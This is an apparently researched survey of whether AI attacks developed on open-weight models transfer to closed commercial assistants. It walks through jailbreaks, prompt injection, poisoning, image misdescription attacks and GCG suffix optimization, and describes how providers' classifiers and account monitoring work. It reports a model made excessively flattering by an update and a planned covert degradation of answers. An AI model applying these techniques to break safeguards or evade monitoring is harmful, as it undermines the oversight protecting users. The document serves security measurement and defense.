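# Do security findings on open-weight AI models hold for closed commercial systems?

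## What it means for a finding on an open model to hold on a closed system

Security research on artificial intelligence studies how people can make a model misbehave, for example by getting it to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse, misread a picture, or follow instructions in a stranger's email. Much of this research uses open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine the model's response to an input. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download, run, inspect and alter the model. The assistants most people use, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are closed systems, which users can reach only through an app or a programming interface (an API). A closed system includes a model whose weights are hidden and any filters, monitoring and account rules the company has added.

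An attack that works on an open model may carry over to a commercial assistant in two ways. The same input may work on the assistant, or the input may fail but the procedure that found it may succeed when the team runs it again on the assistant. Both may also fail because the product has a filter that the open model lacked.

### Five kinds of attack

A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a homework tutor trained to withhold final answers might give one when a pupil asks for it as a line in a play. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. An outsider plants instructions in material that an AI agent (a model that can act, for instance by browsing or sending email) will read, and the agent follows them. A recipe page might carry a sentence in white type telling any AI reader to end its summary by praising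 a product. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, uses "prompt injection" more broadly, for any attack that exploits the mixing of untrusted text with a trusted party's instructions, and calls the planted kind "indirect".

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model interpret it incorrectly. For instance, adding faint grain to a photograph of a cat can make an image classifier label it "toaster". Poisoning means planting chosen examples in a model's training data to change what it learns. If enough fox photographs in a public collection carry the label "dog", a model trained on the collection will label foxes as dogs. A backdoor is a behavior that a model shows only when a secret trigger appears in its input. In Vassilev and colleagues' example, the trigger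 is a small square of white pixels that makes the model give the label the attacker wants. An attacker can install a backdoor through poisoning, or directly if they control the weights.

Jailbreaks, prompt injections and adversarial examples need only a finished model and a way to send it inputs. Poisoning happens while the developer is still training the model, so an outsider has far fewer chances to test poisoning on a closed one.

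### What open weights allow

A researcher who has a model's weights can compute gradients, which measure how much each small change to an input would push the output toward a chosen result. She can then attack the model by optimization, repeatedly computing gradients and changing the input in the most promising direction. She can also fine-tune the model (train it further on her own examples), read its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer), and make a million attempts on her own machine without being monitored.

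Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, black-box if the attacker has little or no knowledge and can only send queries, and gray-box for anything in between. They grant that the white-box case rests on very strong assumptions, but defend it as a test against the worst possible adversary. Even open weights do not quite give an attacker full knowledge. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many "open" releases leave out the training data and code, which makes "open-weight" a more accurate name than "open-source".

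The developer of an open model also gives up control over it. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note that anyone running an open model can switch off a filter that came with it, and that nobody can recall the copies. They contrast two OpenAI releases. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open model with more than 3 million downloads a month. A developer can therefore remove a weakness from its own product by the next day, but the same weakness in an open model persists in every copy that nobody repairs.

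Researchers rely on open models mainly because of this freedom to experiment. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mention one of eight open model families in their titles or abstracts. They found 258 whose experiments required the weights, of which 67% fine-tuned a model and 27% examined its internals. They also reviewed about 200 papers mentioning GPT-4 or Claude 3. All 129 that used those closed models did so by prompting, which means sending inputs and reading outputs. A separate, targeted search found eight papers that had fine-tuned a closed model. Of the eight broad uses the team identified, five require the weights, two mostly require them, and the eighth, prompting, works on both open and closed models.

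CSET had already excluded papers that only prompted open models, so 67% is a share of the work that needed weights. The sample also covers AI research in general, not just security. Still, researchers can't run an experiment on GPT-4 if it needs gradients, so they can only run it on an open model.

Most of the open models in the CSET study have between 7 and 70 billion parameters, which makes them convenient to study because they fit on one graphics processor or a small cluster. But when an attack works on one of these models and fails on a commercial flagship, the flagship's size, its newer training or its filters could each be the reason.

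### What a closed system adds

The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives a fairly full list of the safeguards on three OpenAI models, Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI trains the models to refuse harmful requests. While Sol or Terra writes an answer, classifiers read its activations, and if these suggest harmful content, the system pauses the text until a separate check clears or blocks it. A fast classifier scans every conversation for content about cybersecurity or biological and chemical risks, and passes what it flags to a slower reasoning model that can block the response. OpenAI also reviews accounts with a pattern of worrying requests and may restrict or ban them. Vetted researchers can apply for looser settings.

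According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design that surveys how companies screen traffic, Anthropic similarly guards Claude with one classifier on the input and one on the output, both trained on synthetic examples generated from a written list of what is and is not allowed.

The same attack can succeed against a model and mostly fail against the commercial system built around it. Using automated search, OpenAI found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many requests without redesign. With blocking turned off, Sol under the jailbreak solved 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark, nearly its score without the jailbreak (83.6%). With the safeguards on, it solved 10.0%, and after OpenAI added further mitigations, it solved none. The standard jailbreak evaluation in the same document tests the model without its full production safeguards, so even a developer's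 own published score may not describe what customers use.

Outsiders seldom know how these layers are set. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of providers' controls, lists classifiers whose weights and thresholds are proprietary, and notes that Anthropic has not publicly described the accuracy of its detector for prompt injections in screenshots. OpenAI has disclosed that its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases in a deliberately difficult test set.

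The same product name can also cover different models and instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that sends each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. The router is continuously retrained on user behavior, and smaller versions of the models take over once a user reaches a usage limit. When a safeguard flags a request to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, an older model, Opus 4.8, may answer instead. Anthropic, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, said more than 95% of sessions involve no such fallback. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, the company can also add instructions to Claude's system prompt (the standing text that precedes the user's words) when a classifier detects possible abuse.

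A closed system may also respond differently to two people who send the same prompt. According to the *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can apply a stricter refusal threshold to users flagged as potentially high risk. A researcher who sends hundreds of attacks from one account could be flagged and end up testing a stricter system than ordinary customers use.

Closed systems also change over time. After launching Fable 5, Anthropic retrained its biology classifier to block far fewer harmless questions, as it describes in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. OpenAI revised its fine-tuning interface twice during the CSET team's project. Miller and colleagues add that when a company retires a model version, nobody can replicate the findings made on it.

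The hardest safeguards for a tester to deal with are those that give no sign they have acted. At Fable 5's launch in June 2026, Anthropic planned to subtly lower the quality of answers to requests that seemed aimed at building rival models, as Understanding AI reported in *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. After an outcry, Anthropic revised its description of the safeguard within two days, according to the changelog of its *System Card* (2026). A tester who gets a weak answer from a system with this kind of safeguard cannot tell whether the model lacked the ability or the safeguard weakened the answer.

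Companies can download open models and customize them, as Miller and colleagues note, so some closed commercial products are fine-tuned open models. An attacker who works out which open model a product is based on can download that model. Some safety layers also use open models or models similar to them. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a framework for protecting AI agents, uses the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B to check an agent's inputs and outputs. OpenAI describes the reasoning model in its monitor as "similar to gpt-oss-safeguard", which it has released openly. In such cases, a test on the open model is a test on a close relative of the target. How much that helps an attacker depends on how much later training has made the two models differ.

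### Three kinds of transfer

Researchers develop an attack on an open model, which they call a surrogate because it stands in for the closed target. "The attack transfers" can mean three things.

In replay transfer, an input that worked on the surrogate also works, unchanged, on the target. To establish this, a team needs results for the same inputs on both systems, including inputs that failed on the surrogate. It also needs a control, the plain request with no attack attached, because otherwise it may credit an attack for an answer the target would have given anyway. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. The original study had reported success rates of 31% to 52% for this set with no jailbreak, depending on the model.

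Method transfer means rerunning on the target the procedure that worked on the surrogate, using the target's responses as feedback. The input that succeeds may look nothing like the one that broke the open model. In one pair of experiments in the CSET study, for example, researchers weakened the refusals of the open Llama-2 and the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning each on a handful of adversarial examples, using OpenAI's own interface for GPT-3.5 Turbo. To show that a method transfers, a study must report success on the target, state the number of queries, and compare the result with repeating the plain request that many times.

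Pattern transfer concerns a regularity rather than an attack, such as how many poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor. A harmless example is the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" fails to infer that B is A. According to Miller and colleagues, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama-1 on fictitious statements and found the same failure in both. To support a claim of this kind, researchers must measure the same quantity on open and closed models, preferably at several model sizes, since agreement at one size could be luck. When the pattern concerns a model's original training, usually only the developer can measure it on the closed model.

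One of these claims can fail while another holds. If a replayed input fails, the same method run afresh on the target may still succeed, so a failed replay is weak evidence of safety. The difference also affects a real attacker's risk of detection. A replayed input may need only one query, while a method that learns from the target's responses can need hundreds, and account monitoring is designed to detect runs of suspicious queries.

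### What an attack success rate counts

These studies usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge (a person, a program or another AI model) counts as successful. The rate depends heavily on which attempts go into the denominator.

Suppose a team writes 1,000 attack prompts and tries each one on an open model and a closed system. Of these, 400 work on the open model. Twenty of those 400 also work on the closed system, as do 10 of the 600 that failed on the open model.

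| Result on the open model | Prompts | Successes on the closed system | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| Failed | 600 | 10 | 1.7% |
| All prompts | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |

The team could truthfully report a success rate of 5% or 3% on the closed system. The 5% rate covers only the prompts that had already worked on the open model, so it is the one that matters to someone who tests on an open model and sends on only what works. The 3% rate covers the whole batch. A team that discards the prompts that failed on the open model would miss two useful findings. Prompts that worked on the open model were three times as likely to work on the closed system as those that failed, yet a third of the successes on the closed system came from prompts the open model had resisted.

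Repeated tries distort the figure further. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that published rates usually count goals achieved rather than individual attempts, so a researcher can raise the rate by trying each goal more often. If a prompt has a 1% chance of working on any one try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The number 392 comes from a real comparison on an open Llama 2 model, in which one jailbreak method scored 89% with 392 responses per prompt and another scored 31% with one. On an open model the extra tries only take computing time, while on a commercial service they might get the account banned. Comparing a best-of-392 rate on an open model with a single-try rate on a closed system will make the closed system look much safer than the evidence warrants.

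Judges make mistakes as well, and the effect is largest where real successes are rare. Chouldechova and colleagues give the arithmetic for single tries:

measured rate = (share of real successes the judge catches × true rate) + (share of failures it wrongly counts × (1 − true rate))

In the invented case, suppose the judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 2% of failures as successes. The open model's true rate of 40% would be measured as 37.2%, and the closed system's true rate of 3% as 4.6%. The measured difference would be eightfold instead of thirteenfold, even though the judge's error rates are the same for both.

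Judges' error rates can differ from one model to another. One jailbreak study found that its judges frequently mistook a particular safe behavior of the closed model Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer, but rarely made that mistake on other models. A team relying on those judges would have recorded some failed attacks on Claude as successful.

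## Altered images: from cloud image classifiers to multimodal assistants

Researchers were testing replay transfer on commercial image classifiers years before ChatGPT appeared. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) and *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues attacked online commercial classifiers whose weights they could not see. They sent images to a service and used the labels it returned to train their own model, which they called a substitute. They then used the substitute's gradients to make adversarial examples and sent these to the service, which misclassified many of them.

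A substitute of this kind has an advantage over most surrogates because it is trained on the target's outputs. Collecting those outputs takes queries, though, which a company might notice. An attacker who trains a surrogate on public photographs needs no queries before the attack, but has less reason to expect the surrogate to resemble the target.

### Four cloud services in 2022

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, measured how well attacks work with surrogates trained only on public data. They argue that earlier systematic studies made the problem too easy. For example, many gave the attacker the target's training data, and some used tiny pictures that commercial services were not designed to read. The team attacked four services (Aliyun, Baidu Cloud, AWS Rekognition and Google Cloud Vision) on two tasks, recognizing objects and classifying people by gender.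 They combined surrogates of different designs, depths and training histories with nine attack algorithms, which gave 180 settings. For each task, they applied these settings to 200 photographs, producing 36,000 altered images.

Defining a successful attack was difficult because a cloud service returns several labels at once and draws them from a far larger vocabulary than a laboratory classifier does. For an unaltered image of a baseball, AWS Rekognition returned "Sports" with 91.7% confidence, "Sphere" with 86.7% and "Baseball" with 78.9%. If only the top label counted, this result would be scored as an error even though the image had not been altered. Mao and colleagues therefore had to adapt the usual measures before they could compare the services.

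The attacks transferred poorly on average, but some designs succeeded at a stable rate. The team's example for object recognition is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), one of the simplest attacks. FGSM computes the surrogate's gradient once and shifts every pixel value up or down by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the surrogate's error. More elaborate attacks repeat this step many times and can fit the surrogate too closely.

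The team also checked whether six conclusions from laboratory studies held on the commercial services.

| Laboratory conclusion | Result on the cloud services |
|---|---|
| Simple one-step attacks transfer better than elaborate ones | Held |
| Attacks aimed at one particular wrong label almost never transfer | Held in part: they transferred less well, but at a rate clearly above zero |
| Allowing a larger maximum change per pixel value greatly helps transfer | Held in part: the total change across the picture mattered far more |
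| Simpler surrogates are better | Failed: a surrogate of medium depth could beat both shallower and deeper ones |
| Surrogates from one family of networks, VGG, transfer best | Failed: no family was best |
| Transfer improves as the surrogate's raw score for the wrong label pulls further ahead | Failed in many cases: the gap between the final probabilities was a better guide |

Two of the three failures concern the choice of surrogate. An attacker who followed the laboratory advice would have picked a small VGG network and gained no particular advantage. Some altered images did work against the commercial services, but most of the laboratory findings about how to make them transfer did not hold there, or held only in part.

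### Misdescription and jailbreaks

A multimodal assistant accepts pictures along with text. It typically contains a vision encoder, which turns a picture into numbers, and a connector, which passes these numbers to a language model that writes the reply. When an attacker alters a picture, a classifier can only mislabel it, but a multimodal assistant may misdescribe it or comply with a request the assistant would normally refuse.

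In a misdescription attack, the attacker alters an image so that the assistant describes a decoy, a different picture that the attacker has chosen. In one published example, an altered photograph of a butterfly led GPT-5.4 and other models to describe a person in bed with cats. The victim is whoever relies on the description, so the change has to be hard to see.

In an image jailbreak, the user is the attacker, so the change to the image doesn't need to be hidden. The image can look like colored static, as long as it gets the assistant to answer the forbidden request that comes with it.

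The two attacks also need different controls. An assistant will almost never describe a butterfly as a person in bed without an attack, so researchers can attribute nearly every such description to the attack. An image jailbreak study needs to test the same requests without the attack as a control, because assistants answer some supposedly harmful requests anyway.

### Image jailbreaks

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, searched for image jailbreaks that carry over from one open model to another. They used more than 40 models, including 18 they built themselves. They optimized each image to make a model give harmful and practically useful answers to a range of requests, and used Claude 3 Opus to judge the answers.

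Every image jailbroke the model the team had optimized it against, usually within 500 rounds of optimization. Almost none worked on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or language model. A single image optimized against eight models at once jailbroke all eight, but none outside the group.

Transfer appeared only between models that were nearly identical. In one test, four models started from the same weights and differed only in whether they had received some additional training data. An image made on one of them raised the judge's score on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was made on. In another test, the team made an image on a model after one pass through its training data, then tried it on later versions. By the third pass, the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% the model scored without an attack. The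 team got almost complete transfer to most of these models by attacking eight close relatives of the target together, but this failed when the target's training had included an extra stage.

The team tested no closed system. Still, an attacker will rarely have access to eight models closely related to a commercial assistant, unless the product is a lightly fine-tuned open model. Schaeffer and colleagues stress that they do not claim transferable image jailbreaks are impossible. They suspect that an image has so many adjustable values that an attack can fit one model too closely.

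Their result contradicted an earlier paper by Niu and colleagues, which had reported image jailbreaks that transferred between open models. Schaeffer and colleagues took the paper's example of a successful attack, a request for a fake news story about a political candidate, and sent it to the same model without an image. The model wrote an almost identical story. They also point out that Niu's team had not published how often the models complied without an attack, and had counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, even if it was nonsense. Many of the reported differences between conditions were about 5 percentage points. In Schaeffer's own tests, random sampling alone moved scores by 10 points in either direction.

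A more recent attack does transfer between open models. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents UltraBreak, which uses a single image for all requests. The team developed the attack on one open surrogate model with 7 billion parameters. To keep the image from depending on quirks of the surrogate, they varied its position, angle and size during optimization and rewarded replies with the right meaning instead of one exact wording. On AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests, the average success rate on five other open models rose from 6% without an attack to 52%. The near-total failure that Schaeffer's team found was therefore partly due to their method.

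However, UltraBreak also rewords the request, which has its own effect. The team measured this effect by leaving out the image. The results for two of the open models on SafeBench, another list of requests, were as follows.

| Open model | Plain request | Reworded request, no image | Reworded request with image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 80% | 92% | 88% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 23% | 51% | 73% |

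LLaVA complied with most of the requests without the image, and slightly more often than with it, so the image added nothing. On Qwen-VL-Chat, the image added about 22 points and the new wording 28. The image attack looks more effective on LLaVA only if the last column is read alone.

Cui and colleagues then tried UltraBreak on five closed models. To limit harm and the risk of a ban, they left the most dangerous requests out of these tests, which may help explain why the models answered so many of the others without an attack.

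| Closed model | No attack | UltraBreak | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26% | 39% | +13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28% | 42% | +14 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6% | 16% | +10 |
| GPT-5 | 24% | 26% | +2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 20% | −10 |

The paper does not give the number of requests, but the percentages are consistent with about 50 per model. If that is right, GPT-5 gave one more harmful answer with the attack than without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave five fewer, and the three smaller models each gave five to seven more. The changes for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are too small to rule out chance. The increases on the smaller models are more convincing together than separately, since all three models gave more harmful answers. But the team published no results for these three models with the new wording and no image, so the image's share of the increase is unknown.

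The GPT-5 result shows why these tests need a no-attack baseline. The team also ran two older image attacks on GPT-5, and both scored 24%, the same as the rate without an attack. Without the baseline, a paper could have reported that three image attacks each broke GPT-5 about a quarter of the time. It could also have reported a 20% success rate for an attack on Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though the model gave fewer harmful answers under that attack than without it.

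Cui and colleagues attribute the weak results on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the models' size. In their tests on open models, transfer generally improved with a larger surrogate and worsened with a larger target. They estimate that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are at least ten times the size of the surrogate they used. Size may be the cause, but the two models also had newer safety training than the smaller closed models, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of size.

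These results all concern images that researchers optimized with gradients. An attack called FigStep instead puts the forbidden request in the picture as ordinary typed text. It needs a new picture for every request, but no surrogate. In Cui's tests on SafeBench, FigStep averaged 67% on the same five open models, close to UltraBreak's 71%. Cui's team did not test FigStep on the closed models.

### Misdescription attacks

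The evidence for misdescription is much stronger. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents M-Attack, which uses three open image encoders from the CLIP family as surrogates. CLIP models learn from captioned pictures to give each picture an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its content, so two pictures of dogs get similar embeddings. M-Attack makes many small changes to the starting picture until random crops of it have embeddings close to the decoy's.

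The crops mattered a great deal. Li and colleagues had noticed that failed attacks tended to spread noise evenly over the picture, without recognizable detail, and that commercial models often described the results as blurry or abstract. Matching crops instead of the whole picture concentrated the changes into shapes that resembled parts of the decoy.

In the main test, the team changed each pixel's red, green and blue values by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 6% of the range. They altered 100 images, each with its own decoy. To score an attack, they had the commercial model describe both the altered picture and the decoy, and an AI judge rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. They counted a score above 0.3 as a success. As a stricter test, they listed several keywords for each decoy and checked how many appeared in the description of the altered picture.

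| Closed model | Similarity above 0.3 | More than half the keywords | All the keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 54% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 53% | 15% |
| o1 | 94% | 67% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 53% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 16% | 3% |

The success rate of over 90% in the paper's subtitle is accurate for the three OpenAI models under the loosest criterion. If a success requires more than half the keywords, the rate on those models drops to between 53% and 67%. Most of the attacks failed on the two Claude models under any criterion. Success rates also differed more between companies when the changes to the picture were smaller. With a limit of 8 instead of 16, M-Attack succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-4o, but only 46% on Gemini and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

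Li's team also ran an older attack under the same limit, which serves as a rough control. It altered the pictures by a similar amount but scored 2% or less on GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A noisy picture therefore almost never matches the decoy by accident, so nearly all of M-Attack's successes are due to the attack itself.

In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retested M-Attack on newer models alongside their own attack, O-Attack. O-Attack uses the same three CLIP encoders and the same limit of 16. M-Attack compares only the encoders' final outputs, while O-Attack also matches the decoy in several earlier layers and uses written captions of the decoy as well as the picture. The team never queried the target models while making an image, so this is replay transfer in the strict sense. Making one image took about four minutes on a single consumer graphics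 card.

The main test used 1,000 starting images and 1,000 decoys, and an attack counted as successful if the similarity score was above 0.5. Across ten models that the team calls "frontier commercial", the average success rate was 77.1% for O-Attack and 36.2% for M-Attack. The label is misleading, because the team describes four of the ten as open-weight. It describes another four as proprietary, so the two groups can be compared directly.

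| Model | Access to weights | M-Attack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 29.1% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 42.8% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Closed | 38.2% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | Closed | 37.6% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 | Open | 40.9% | 83.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 49.5% | 79.7% |
| GLM-4.6V | Open | 52.2% | 84.7% |
| MiMo V2.5 | Open | 31.1% | 62.3% |

O-Attack averages 81% on the four closed models and 77% on the four open ones. M-Attack averages 37% on the closed models and 43% on the open ones. For this kind of attack, testing only the open models would have given a good estimate for the closed ones. One likely reason is that a request to describe a picture of a butterfly contains nothing harmful, so refusal training and filters have little to act on.

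M-Attack's reported success rate fell from 95% on GPT-4o to 29.1% on GPT-5.4 between the two papers, but the figures are not directly comparable because Nie's team required a similarity of 0.5 instead of 0.3. Some of the decline is probably real. The average similarity on GPT-5.4 was 0.325, and with 29.1% of scores above 0.5, at most 89% could have exceeded 0.3, which is still below 95%. On Claude, the success rate rose from 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the looser criterion to 42.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 under the stricter one. M-Attack's success on a company's model in 2025 was therefore a poor guide to its success on that company's model a year later.

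The similarity score is lenient about detail, and Nie and colleagues show replies that mix the original picture with the decoy. When they altered a photograph of a toy fire engine to resemble geese on water, Gemini described a surreal composite of a duck and a toy-like structure. A user who read that would know something was wrong with the picture. As the team raised the similarity threshold for success toward 0.9, the success rate on many models approached zero. The attack is good at changing the main subject of a description but much less reliable at producing a complete and convincing account of the decoy.

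Two further tests do not use the similarity score, and both include results for unaltered pictures. In the first, the team asked six of the models questions about photographs. Average accuracy fell from 60.7% on the originals to 16.1% after O-Attack, so the altered pictures misled the models when they answered questions as well as when they wrote descriptions.

The second test used misdescription to defeat a safety check. The team asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 whether pictures contained violence, sexual content, illegal activity or shocking material.

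| Model | Unsafe pictures detected, unaltered | Unsafe pictures detected, after O-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.3% | 9.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.7% | 1.0% |

GPT-5.5 missed 91% of the altered pictures, but it had already missed 24% of the originals, so the attack accounts for about 67 percentage points. That is still a very large effect, and it would matter to any platform that screens uploads with such a model.

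Giving the models more time to reason did not reliably protect them. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack succeeded 64% of the time with reasoning turned off and 70% with high reasoning effort. Li and colleagues saw a similar result with o1, and suggested that these models reason only over text, after the vision component has misread the picture.

The claim that image attacks transfer from open models to closed ones is well supported for attacks that make a model misdescribe an image. Images optimized against one set of open encoders misled current models from at least four companies. The claim is mostly unsupported for jailbreaks. Optimized images modestly increased jailbreak success on three small commercial models and had no clear effect on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, but this was a small test with one surrogate model, so a better attack might still work.

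## Machine-optimized jailbreak suffixes, 2023 to 2026

Gradients can produce text jailbreaks as well as image jailbreaks. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). It adds a suffix, usually apparent gibberish, to a request the model would normally refuse. The team made its suffixes on small open models and reported that they also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. Many researchers concluded that anyone with an open model could mass-produce attacks on commercial ones.

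### How GCG uses an open model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. GCG relies on the tendency of a model that has begun to comply with a request to carry on. The search therefore ignores the rest of the answer and tries only to make a compliant opening more likely. It does this by reducing a quantity called the loss:

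loss = −log p(compliant opening | request + suffix)

Tokens can't be changed by tiny amounts the way an image can, only swapped for other tokens. With tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary, testing every swap at every position would take too long. GCG therefore uses the gradient to estimate how much each swap would lower the loss, and makes a shortlist of the best candidates. These estimates are rough, so it picks some swaps at random from the shortlist, runs the model on each to compute the true loss, and keeps the best. It then repeats the process from the new suffix. To make one suffix that works for many requests and on several models, GCG adds up the losses for all of them.

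An attacker needs the model's weights to compute the gradient. Computing the loss requires the model's probability for a phrase it did not write, but a commercial assistant usually returns only its own text. Zou and colleagues also tested 512 swaps in each of 500 rounds, or 256,000 in all, for a single request. Account monitoring would probably catch a customer who sent that many versions of one forbidden request.

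### The 2023 results

Zou and colleagues optimized two suffixes on two open Vicuna chat models, and a third on those models plus two Guanaco models. They used 25 harmful requests to optimize the suffixes and 388 other requests to test them. The headline success rates were 87.9% on GPT-3.5, 53.6% on GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude 2.

These rates count a request as a success if any of four prompts worked. Three of the prompts each used one suffix, and the fourth joined all three. The rates for single suffixes were much lower. The paper's results table gives slightly lower any-of-four rates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than its text does.

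| Closed model | No suffix | Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | Any of four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

PaLM-2 had even more chances to fail. Its replies varied between tries, so the team checked eight per prompt and counted a success if any was harmful. The 66% figure is therefore based on up to 32 replies per request.

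The team also tried asking the models to begin their answers with a compliant phrase. GPT-4 then answered 13.1% of the requests, so the optimized suffixes added about 16 to 21 percentage points over the plain instruction. This gain is far smaller than the headline rate suggests, but still substantial for text that the team had never tuned on GPT-4.

The choice of surrogate mattered. Adding the Guanaco models raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%, but lowered it slightly on GPT-4. Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models may have been more vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs, which would make the surrogate partly an imitation of the target. They also found that transfer improved during the first half of the search and then declined, a sign that the suffix had begun to fit the surrogates too closely.

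### A test on 13 open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested how general this transfer was. They used GCG to make three suffixes on each of three sets of surrogates from the 2023 study, then tried the suffixes on 13 open models. For each model, they measured how much adding a suffix to a request raised the share of harmful replies.

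The suffixes did not transfer consistently, and the results depended on how developers had trained the models. Developers had trained seven of the 13 models mainly to imitate example answers, and the suffixes worked on some of these, such as Koala-7B, but not on others. They had trained the other six, from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, with preference optimization, which compares alternative answers and pushes the model toward the preferred one. On all six, the average increase in harmful replies was close to zero. Suffixes made on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 failed even on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa.

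Part of the reason is that GCG barely worked on several of these six models even when the team had their weights, which left few working suffixes to try on the target. Suffixes made directly on the larger Llama 2 raised its rate of harmful replies by only 4 points on average. *AnchorRep* (2026), a paper on defenses, similarly reports that GCG succeeded 77% of the time when run directly on the open model Mistral, but 5% of the time on Llama-3-8B.

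However, something other than preference optimization may have protected the six models. Meade's team trained a small 1.3-billion-parameter model both ways on the same data, and GCG broke both versions about equally easily. The larger models' developers had also used more data, and some had hired people to look for weaknesses before release.

Meade and colleagues do not dispute the 2023 measurements, and they got similar results when they repeated the original setup on the open models that both studies had tested. Their suffixes also transferred to GPT-3.5 but had little effect on GPT-4. They drew no firm conclusion from the closed models, because OpenAI could have patched them and outsiders did not know which filters and system prompts it used. A patch is plausible, since Zou's team had shared its findings with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing.

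The claim about GPT-3.5 therefore held up in an independent test, but the broader belief that a suffix made on one model will break most others did not. The 2023 study had tested several open models, but few had safety training like that of the Llama 2 chat models.

### Better optimizers and newer targets

If suffixes transfer poorly because GCG is a weak optimizer, a stronger optimizer should produce suffixes that transfer better. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Guiding not Forcing* that GCG wastes effort by optimizing for one exact opening to the model's response. Models differ in how they phrase and format a compliant answer. Llama 3, for example, tends to put the first step of a list in bold, unlike Llama 2. A suffix that forces one model into an unnatural format may therefore be overcoming an obstacle that other models don't have.

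A looser objective raised the success rate on Llama-3-8B itself from 31.5% to 85.2%, so some of the resistance Meade's team saw in preference-trained models was due to a limitation of GCG. A second improved method, *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), reached 100% on Llama-2-7B with a suffix optimized for each request.

Both teams then replayed suffixes on closed models. In the table below, the Llama rows come from Yang's team and the Vicuna rows from Xu's. The teams used different requests and judges, so only rows for the same surrogate can be compared fairly.

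| Surrogate | Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | GCG | 46.8% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Improved | 72.2% | 13.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | GCG | 57.3% | 6.7% |
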